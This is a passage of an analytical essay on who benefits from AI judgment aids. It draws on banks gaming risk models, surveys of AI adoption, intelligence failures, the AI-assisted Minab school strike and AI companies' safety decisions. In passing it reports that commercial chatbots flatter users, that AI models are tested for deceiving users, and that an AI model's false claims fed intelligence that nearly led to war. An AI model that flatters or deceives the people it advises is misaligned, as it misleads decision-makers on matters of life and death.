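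A powerful risk officer could produce this result by stopping bad deals. When a trader proposes buying mortgage securities, the officer estimates how much they would lose in a crash, and the bank buys fewer of them or none. At a bank where the risk officer is junior and badly paid, the bank files the same estimate and buys the securities anyway. The advice may be equally good at both banks, but only the first officer has the authority to block the purchase.

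Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose a bank's directors dislike risk, so they lend carefully and also hire a strong risk officer. The bank would have come through the crisis well even if the officer had done nothing. Statistical controls can account for differences that researchers measure, such as a bank's size, but they can't fully account for differences in how much directors fear a loss.

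Selection may also work the other way if banks that know their business is dangerous hire strong risk officers because of that danger, just as people who expected to need a nursing home bought more insurance. The index would then understate how much strong risk officers reduce risk. Researchers could test this by studying a rule that forced some banks to strengthen risk management but exempted slightly smaller ones. Without such evidence, the result shows that cautious judgment and low risk go together in banks, but it remains uncertain how much of the safety comes from the advice.

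Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied a case where a bank's risk estimates also affected how much capital it needed. Capital is the shareholders' money that a bank must use to fund part of its lending, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under international rules that came into force in the 2000s, banks with approved internal models could use their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, and lower estimates reduced the capital they needed.

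An optimistic risk model can let a bank lend more with the same capital. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its loans after weighting them for risk. If the loans count in full, €100 million of lending needs €8 million of capital. If the bank's model rates them safe enough to count at half their value, the bank needs only €4 million and can use the other €4 million to support another €100 million of similar loans, doubling its lending. But the loans may be as risky as the full weighting assumed, and losses of 4%, rather than 8%, would now wipe out the bank's capital.

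In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined loans in Germany and found that banks' models understated risk, and more so at banks that had more to gain from it. If these were honest mistakes, they should not depend on how much capital they saved the bank. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, which suggests that the people setting the prices knew these loans were riskier than the banks reported to the regulator.

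These banks behaved more like indifferent actors than misjudging ones. They apparently had a good estimate of the danger and used it where it earned them money, but the estimate they showed to outsiders served their existing goal of lending more. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped the taxpayer much, because the banks didn't want to report the results.

The same could happen with AI forecasters if a regulator lets a company choose the forecast that decides whether it may go ahead. The company could keep asking until it got a reassuring forecast, then submit that one. A regulator could reduce the temptation by running a forecaster itself, which would cost little, and by comparing each company's past forecasts with what later happened. It would still need the company's data, and a company willing to understate a risk may also be selective about the data it shares.

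## Surveys and usage figures on who adopts AI

Financial firms seem to buy AI forecasts sooner than governments do, but the known investments and contracts are too few to measure the gap. Surveys and official inventories count users more directly, and they provide the best evidence against the hopeful view that cautious actors benefit more. They show that people and institutions that worry about harm are often wary of new tools, including ones that would protect them. Most of this evidence concerns AI in general rather than judgment aids.

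### A government behind its companies

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI. Private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using it less than most Americans. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for civilian agencies.

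Some of the causes have nothing to do with caution. Agencies are short of technical staff, their computer systems are old, and much of their data isn't in a form that AI can use. Other causes do involve caution. Strict security rules keep many products out, and buying the rest takes a long time. An official who tries something new risks blame if it fails and gets little reward if it works. Companies that don't change lose business to competitors, and experience with one AI system makes the next easier to adopt, so Vaintrob expected the gap to grow.

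The security rules are good evidence for the gloomy view. They exist because a leak or a hijacked system could hurt people, so in this case concern about harm delays adoption. The fear of blame mainly protects officials' careers, as it did when intelligence agency managers resisted numerical forecasts.

Vaintrob worries that a government without AI will be unable to oversee the companies that have it, but thinks hasty adoption could be dangerous. Whoever controls the government's AI systems might misuse them, agencies might rely on AI that isn't reliable enough, and other countries might speed up in response. Moving slowly now makes hasty adoption more likely later, because after an attack or an embarrassing failure, leaders might order agencies to catch up and leave them little time for testing.

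Some readers objected that a government that depends on AI products may become reluctant to regulate their makers, and that a more capable government doesn't always act in the public's interest. Vaintrob replied that companies would have even more influence over a government with no expertise of its own. Both could be right, since officials might understand AI better and still hesitate to restrict a company whose software their office relies on.

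More recent data suggest that government employees have nearly caught up. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports Gallup surveys from the last quarter of 2025, in which 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector. But 25% of private-sector employees used it several times a week, compared with 21% in the public sector.

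That four-point gap in frequent use probably amounts to less than a year of growth. The share of public employees who used AI at all had risen by 15 points in about 18 months, and if frequent use grew even half as fast, it would rise four points in about ten months. But the public sector has more office jobs, where AI use is highest, so the gap would probably be wider among people in similar jobs. In the public sector, 37% of employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector, so an official who drafts emails with a chatbot may work in a department that has no plans to use AI in its decisions.

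Managers' support seems to matter a great deal. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those whose managers gave little support. In private organisations, the figures were 80% and 44%. Gallup's tracking for August 2026 still lists managers' support as the strongest driver of widespread adoption. However, some managers may have become supportive because their staff already used AI, and a manager who encourages its use isn't necessarily prudent.

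The private sector is also a poor proxy for reckless actors, because it includes hospitals and insurers as well as companies that pollute rivers, and a government can be more dangerous than any of them. The surveys are therefore evidence that public bodies were slow to adopt AI, but not that reckless organisations adopted it quickly.

### What American agencies use AI for

Federal agencies have to publish inventories of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that they listed 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Some of the increase probably comes from clearer reporting instructions, and some agencies pad their lists with ordinary statistical software. Some intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, which is the biggest federal buyer, are exempt.

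Five large agencies account for more than half of the uses. Large agencies listed an average of 211 each, midsize ones 48 and small ones 5. Brookings's figures imply about 450 uses at the Department of Health and Human Services, 370 at Veterans Affairs and 315 at the Department of Justice. Nearly 60% of the projects with a reported stage were pilots or hadn't started operating.

The inventories don't separate decision support from routine work, and many of the uses they list speed up office tasks. At Veterans Affairs, 45% of uses support health and medical services, and at the Department of Justice, 54% support law enforcement, but a tool in either group might either advise a doctor or detective or type up their notes.

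The official category closest to judgment aids is "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects. It covers 445 uses, or 12.3% of the total. Judgment aids usually inform a decision without being its main basis, so this category misses many of them. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 uses from the most serious category, more than half of them on the grounds that the output wasn't the main basis for a decision. The 32 included machine-learning tools that are clearly judgment aids, because they help FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first.

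Brookings blames the remaining delays on a shortage of specialists, a risk-averse culture and rules written for older software. Agencies start planning a budget 18 months before the financial year begins, so the AI they had in mind may be out of date by the time it does. Asking the public for feedback on a tool can require an approval that takes six to nine months. Technologists who had successfully expanded pilot projects said it helped when a supervisor explicitly allowed them to experiment.

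Agencies can be slow to adopt AI without being careful about what they adopt. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or ways to appeal. Agencies may have safeguards they didn't report, but if they don't, the public has waited longer for useful tools without getting much extra safety.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

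Waiting to adopt a tool makes more sense when a bad one could kill someone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI spreads slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. They had earlier collected about 50 examples of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

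A major reason, they argue, is that complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already found. A hospital that was slow to adopt this tool would have been better off.

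Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will stay slow in such areas, but newer figures only partly fit that prediction. The National CIO Review's *Gallup Data Shows Steady Growth in Workplace AI Use* reports that 60% of technology employees use AI at least a few times a week and that use in healthcare is far lower. But use is also low in retail, where mistakes are rarely fatal. In finance, where mistakes can be very expensive, Makridis puts frequent use at 40%. How much of a job is done at a desk seems to explain these differences at least as well as how serious errors are.

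Individuals already use AI for serious matters. Stanford researchers studied conversations with Claude, and Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that 56% of those containing a task to act on involved something consequential or high-stakes. Twelve percent were high-stakes, meaning the result could substantially affect someone's work, legal position, finances or personal life. The high-stakes share was nearly a quarter for legal and financial guidance. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), the data included conversations with Claude Code, a programming tool, so some of the consequential work was probably software.

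This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who are mainly concerned with what institutions install. A cautious hospital might spend years evaluating a diagnostic system before installing it, while its doctors put difficult cases to a chatbot the hospital hasn't tested.

### Whether worried people use AI less

Surveys of individuals come closer to measuring caution about harm. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed a British government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. They scored each person from 0 to 1 by how many of four dangers the person associated with AI: harm to mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs. The score is meant to capture concern for society rather than people's fears about their own use.

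It helped predict who used AI for personal purposes at least once a week, especially among women. For women over 35, it was the best predictor tested, ahead of education, occupation and how well people said they understood AI, and for women aged 18 to 35 it was the second best. The predictions still weren't very accurate. Given one frequent user and one other person, the models would pick out the frequent user between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

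Overall, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used AI frequently. Among people worried about AI's effect on mental health, the gap grew to 16.8 points. This wider gap might reflect unusually frequent use by worried men rather than worry deterring women, so Stephany and Duszynski also matched people from the two years by age, sex, education and occupation. Among young women, greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with an increase in uptake from 14% to 34%. The increase for young men, from 22% to 38%, could be due to chance.

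*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most people who didn't use generative AI had negative opinions of its abilities and effects, while users overwhelmingly had positive ones. The survey didn't follow the same people over time, so optimism might lead people to use AI, or using it might make them more optimistic. If familiarity calms people's fears, the link between worry and low use will partly disappear as more people try AI.

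Some of the worry may also be about uncertainty rather than harm. Northeastern University (2026) describes research in the United States and Canada in which women were more sceptical than men about AI at work, but only when its economic effects were uncertain. Better evidence about what AI does might therefore persuade some cautious people to use it.

Of the evidence here, these surveys come closest to measuring concern for others, and they are modest evidence against the hopeful view. But they measure concern about harm that AI might do, not harm that the respondent might do, so someone who avoids chatbots because data centres use too much electricity may still drive drunk.

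### Cotton farmers who waited

A study of Chinese farmers measured their willingness to take risks and compared it with when they adopted Bt cotton, a genetically modified variety that kills bollworms, the main cotton pest in China. Bt cotton cut production costs by nearly 28%, mostly by saving on pesticide and labour, and its harvests were no riskier than those of ordinary cotton. Yet the last farmers in the study to adopt it did so about ten years after the first.

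For *Time to Change What to Sow*, Liu (2013) surveyed 320 farmers in four provinces in 2006 and measured their attitudes to risk by having them choose between pairs of lotteries. At any given time, a clearly risk-averse farmer who hadn't yet switched was 31% less likely to do so than a risk-neutral one. Farmers who were especially sensitive to losses also switched later, so both groups went longer without a product that would have protected them.

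The reason was probably distrust. In an earlier survey, 70 of 72 farmers who hadn't switched in the first year said they were unsure the seed worked. They had some grounds for doubt, because the government advisers who recommended the seed earned more when farmers bought more supplies.

A simplified version of Liu's model shows why trust matters. Suppose a farmer growing ordinary cotton spends 50 yuan on pesticide in a normal year and 100 in a bad one. Bt seed costs 10 yuan more. If it works, he needs no pesticide and pays only the extra 10 in either year. If it fails, he pays 60 or 110. A cautious farmer who trusts the seed should be keen to replace an unpredictable bill with a small fixed one, but one who doubts it sees a risk of paying 110, which is more than a bad year costs him now.

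Caution can therefore speed up or delay adoption, depending on what the person believes about the tool. This may explain why careful people are quick to buy some kinds of insurance, which is familiar, but slow to try AI. The models of advice predict that cautious people will seek out a forecaster, but this prediction seems to rest on too strong an assumption, because the cautious manager in the drilling example already knows how accurate her forecaster is. If she thought it might be worthless, she could reasonably decide not to use it. Publishing AI forecasters' scores might then attract cautious users in particular, much as the West Point cadets paid more attention to an AI adviser that the researchers described as well tested.

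In *Risk preferences and pesticide use by cotton farmers in China*, Liu and Huang (2013) found that more risk-averse farmers used more pesticide, while farmers who were more sensitive to losses used less. The more risk-averse farmers seem to have relied more heavily on the kind of protection they knew. A cautious ministry might similarly respond to a new danger by commissioning another report from its usual experts.

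The evidence has weaknesses. Liu measured attitudes to risk after every farmer had switched. In one alternative analysis, the effect of risk aversion could have been due to chance, although the effect of sensitivity to losses remained. Like the people buying insurance, the farmers were mainly protecting themselves.

### How much AI use is advice

It would be hard to tell from a survey who uses AI as a judgment aid, even if the survey measured caution perfectly, because people also use AI for many other tasks. AI companies publish figures on what people ask for, but the share that counts as advice depends heavily on the definition.

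The broadest figure is the 49% of ChatGPT messages that asked for advice or information. A narrower category in the same research, practical guidance, made up about 29% of messages, according to the United Nations University. That category includes workout plans and tutoring, which rarely involve a decision that could hurt anyone. The narrowest figure comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In about 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations, people wanted a view on what to do next, such as whether to take a job or move across the world.

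These percentages come from different products, and some count messages while others count conversations, so they aren't exactly comparable. Still, 6% is probably the best guide to how often people ask a chatbot for help with a personal decision. It covers only personal guidance, so it may leave out a manager asking whether to close a factory.

The mix of uses also changes as new people join. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students on holiday asked for less help with coursework and more casual users had signed up. So the change doesn't necessarily mean that anyone relied on Claude more for advice. At OpenAI, practical guidance was still among the leading uses in 2026, along with writing and looking for information.

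The ChatGPT figures provide little information about powerful institutions. OpenAI reports that about 70% of consumer use is unrelated to work, and its more recent data exclude company accounts and its programming tool, Codex. A bank or ministry that used ChatGPT through an organisational account to weigh a dangerous decision might not appear in the figures.

The companies' figures also don't separate tactical requests from open questions about whether to go ahead, and the surveys of people's concerns don't record what respondents typed into the chatbot.

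## Cases of leaders, armies and AI companies

Individual cases can include some details that surveys leave out, such as what a leader heard before a decision and how he responded. They can show how a mechanism works, but not how common it is. Historians study disasters more than near misses, and they already know which of the reports a leader received turned out to be right. Hardly anyone remembers the ignored warnings that proved wrong. Before the Gulf War of 1991, some forecasters expected thousands of American deaths. President George H. W. Bush went to war anyway, and about 150 Americans died in battle. If the forecasters had been right, his decision would probably be a standard example of a leader ignoring warnings.

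### Three wars

In 1941 Stalin had to decide whether to prepare for a German attack, and his spies gave him plenty of warning. Five days before the invasion, the head of state security, Vsevolod Merkulov, sent him a report in which a source inside the German air force's headquarters said that preparations were complete and a strike could come at any time. Stalin wrote an obscenity about the source on the report and called him a disinformer.

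Some of the analysis had been slanted before it reached Stalin. He had ordered several heads of military intelligence shot. In March, their successor, Filipp Golikov, summarised several possible German invasion plans, including one close to the real plan. He then concluded, as Stalin believed, that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation from the British or even the Germans.

Stalin had some reason to doubt the warnings. Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war, German agents were spreading false explanations for the troops on the border, and several of the predicted dates for an attack had passed without one. He also feared that mobilising would provoke Hitler. He was careful in a way, but about the wrong danger, so he counts as a misjudging actor. An AI forecaster that combined the spies' reports with sightings of German troops might have put the chance of an attack high enough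 to justify preparing. But someone who thinks his enemies are planting evidence can dismiss any forecast based on it, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

The American case for invading Iraq rested on analysis that was wrong. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear part. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the agencies' conclusions were plausible given what their analysts knew, but that the analysts were far too sure of them. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain without reversing their conclusions.

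Jervis thought political pressure did little to distort the estimate. Joshua Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), argues instead that leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy press their agencies to support it, and that leaders in Washington and London did so in 2002.

Other analysis was broadly right but made no visible difference. Paul Pillar, then the agencies' senior analyst for the Middle East, oversaw assessments of what Iraq would be like after Saddam Hussein. In January 2003 the analysts warned of a long, difficult transition and a serious risk of violence between Iraqi groups. Pillar later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He said no policymaker asked him for such an assessment until a year after the invasion.

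If Pillar is right, this was tactical use, because the administration wanted analysis that would help it win support for the war. A more accurate estimate of Iraq's weapons might therefore not have changed its mind. If the agencies had put the chance that Iraq had chemical weapons at 75%, officials who wanted to invade could still have argued that the risk was too great. The estimate would more likely have affected Congress and allied governments, which might have been harder to convince.

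Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its security service, the FSB, seems to have told the Kremlin what it wanted to hear. According to a Washington Post investigation published that August, the FSB had commissioned polls that found many Ukrainians ready to resist, but it still confidently told the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv would soon fall. Better analysis was also public. Three weeks before the invasion, a retired colonel, Mikhail Khodarenok, warned in a Russian newspaper that nobody in Ukraine would greet the army with flowers. It isn't publicly known whether Putin saw the polls or the article.

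*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how a calculating dictator can end up so badly informed. Repression makes a revolt less likely for now but makes losing power more dangerous for him. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when he chooses subordinates, as in the viziers model, and becomes more likely to make a disastrous decision. The model may fit Putin well, but fear and loyalty can't explain the whole error, because American officials, who had correctly predicted the invasion and had no reason to flatter him, also thought Kyiv could fall within days.

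### A warning that worked

Leaders sometimes act on analysis they dislike. In December 2007 the US intelligence agencies published the main findings of an intelligence estimate, including their judgment that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. President George W. Bush had been warning the world about that programme. He wrote in his memoir that the estimate had tied his hands on military action, though he also gave other reasons for not attacking, including the danger to Iraq.

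The estimate could restrain Bush without persuading him, because an attack would have been much harder to justify once Congress, the public and allied governments had read its findings. A secret report with the same conclusion couldn't have restrained him that way. Published AI forecasts might similarly restrain leaders who would ignore private ones, although a leader who expected publication might make sure nobody in his government requested a forecast.

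Specialists don't expect better analysis to change policy by itself. *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of essays in Jervis's honour. Two contributors, Richard Betts and the former CIA analyst Stephen Marrin, think that intelligence influences policymakers less than it should. Marrin adds that better intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes, and wants analysts and policymakers to work together much more closely. That could help officials absorb what analysts know, but if Rovner is right about Iraq, it could also make it easier for officials to pressure analysts.

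### Whether AI would tell a dictator the truth

An AI adviser may mislead a ruler even though he needn't fear that it will seize his throne. In *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI may make autocrats' mistakes worse. Democratic leaders learn about their failures from voters and critics. Autocrats silence both, so they are tempted to use machine learning, which seems to reveal what their subjects think without letting them speak freely. But when people are afraid to complain, the system has few complaints to learn from. It may then present the ruler's own assumptions as findings, and those at the top will find the bias hardest to see.

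Suppose a government uses AI to estimate the harvest in 100 districts. The harvest has failed in 40 of them, but officials in 30 of those are afraid to admit it. An AI that learns only from the officials' reports will find just ten failures. If the government sets grain quotas based on that estimate, 30 districts will have to hand over food they don't have. Something similar happened without AI during Mao's Great Leap Forward, when local officials exaggerated their harvests and the state took grain from people who were starving.

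On the other hand, an AI has no career or family to protect, so it may report what an official doesn't dare to. With satellite images of the fields, it could find most of the 40 failed harvests, whatever the officials wrote. It could also read foreign newspapers that no subordinate would show the ruler.

The people who run the AI still have careers to protect, though, and they choose its data, write its instructions and decide which answers to pass on. Even in a democracy, they may have reason to be nervous. In 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted President Trump. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, for CNN, that the White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. An engineer whose AI reached the same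 conclusion might hesitate to forward it. Commercial chatbots flatter their users even without such pressure.

Farrell and colleagues wrote a few months before ChatGPT's release. Their argument fits systems trained on a government's own records better than it fits current language models, which learn from text from around the world. A government can still train or filter such a model to follow the official line. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", although the leadership could exempt the chatbots it uses itself.

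Much therefore depends on whether the ruler suspects he is misinformed. If he does, he can order a system that checks officials' reports against independent data. A ruler who is sure he already knows the truth needs such a system more but sees no reason to buy one.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, the US military had hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's AI software, the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested a direction of attack and suitable munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

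On the first day, an American airstrike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The mistake began with US databases that still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards military facility. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

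Press accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who said that human analysts had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. An internet search would have found the school. Later reports give Maven a larger role. Bloomberg's sources, quoted by EconoTimes, said that the software had recommended the site as a target and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted its recommendations too much. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

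These accounts are compatible. Human analysts could have left a wrong entry in a database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation within minutes, and busy officers could have approved it because they assumed somebody had checked. In that case the software would have worked as designed but left less time for anyone to catch the mistake.

The officers apparently had warnings too. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, and did so for "expediency" at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If this is right, the commanders overrode a simple judgment aid. Bloomberg also reported that the military's specialists in preventing civilian harm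 never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. An institution can also remove cautious advice in advance, by cutting the staff who would give it or limiting their role.

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. Central Command received the investigators' report in April. In early July, Cohen found that the Pentagon still hadn't ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One US official replied that the investigation had replaced that review and was taking longer because the failures went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. By 26 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still published nothing.

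### How to fight and whether to fight

Maven helped the military carry out the president's decision to attack Iran. This was tactical use on a huge scale, and none of these reports describes Maven advising anyone on whether to attack. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that such systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether faster and more numerous strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have confused hitting more targets with winning. By July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war went on.

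Warnings about the war itself seem to have come from people rather than AI. New York Magazine's *Trump's Iran War Was Even More Reckless Than We Realized* (2026) lists warnings that it says Trump ignored or dismissed. Critics chose these warnings with hindsight, so the list has the same weakness as the older cases.

The military benefited from AI by its own standards. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026) reports that an Air Force commander credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to pilots from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made the crews safer. There is less sign of benefit to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into the early use of Maven in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm.

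Similar technology could have made the Iran strikes more careful if the military had asked. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and began using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The change, which came only after a disaster, supports the idea that an institution's priorities determine whether it uses AI for speed or for checking.

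AI may already have worsened a decision about whether to fight. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, describes a report that a human-written analysis relied on false claims from an AI model and nearly led to war. If the report is accurate, officials may have come close to war believing they were responding to a real threat. In the drilling example, an overrated forecaster did similar harm by misleading a manager who would otherwise have been careful.

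### AI companies' own decisions

AI companies have the best access to judgment aids and make some of the most dangerous decisions. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. If access and skill were the only obstacles, these companies would also ask AI whether to train and release their next models.

There is hardly any public record of AI companies using AI to help decide whether to keep building more powerful models. They do use it to test the models they build. Anthropic, for example, has AI systems probe new models for dangerous behaviour, and its staff can consider the results when deciding whether to release them. These tests are a real but narrow aid to judgment. They can reveal that a model deceives its users, but not whether a company should be building more powerful models at all. No leading company seems to have published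 a case in which it stopped after an AI advised it to.

This silence is weak evidence, because companies keep most such discussions private and may ask AI for strategic advice every day. Still, there are good reasons to expect them to use AI more for coding than for deciding whether to proceed. Code is useful immediately, and a company can benefit from it without giving up a plan. A company racing its rivals has little use for a private estimate of the danger. It also has an unusual reason to distrust the advice, because the AI would be assessing the company that trained it, and perhaps its own successor.

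There is slightly more evidence on how these companies treat their human advisers. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that by early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

Outsiders can't tell from this exchange whether OpenAI ignored sound warnings or considered them and reasonably disagreed. People who resign in protest aren't typical of safety staff, and a company has an interest in saying that it listens. A record of the concerns staff raised and what the company did about each would be much more informative. The dispute is also evidence only about human advice. Executives might find a chatbot's objections easier to dismiss than a colleague's, because a chatbot can't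 resign and talk to reporters. But it would be awkward for a company to reject the judgment of a product it sells as an adviser.

### Politicians who ask chatbots

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, and critics complained that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. He said he asked the chatbots what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite.

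The record is more exact for Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In March 2025 New Scientist published his ChatGPT history, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "quantum" meant. The question about podcasts was tactical. The answer to the one about small businesses could have influenced what he thought the government should do, though that question wasn't about whether a policy was worth having.

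Kristersson comes closer to asking for a challenge when he asks about the complete opposite, but he may not do so often, and he didn't say whether an answer had ever changed a decision. Neither man needed an analyst or a budget to consult a chatbot, but the US intelligence agencies' prediction market depended on both.

The cases of two politicians can't show whether cautious leaders use chatbots more than reckless ones. These cases became public because one leader talked freely to a newspaper and the other governed under a freedom of information law. A minister in a secretive government could be asking a chatbot how to jail his opponents, or whether he should, and journalists couldn't request the transcript.
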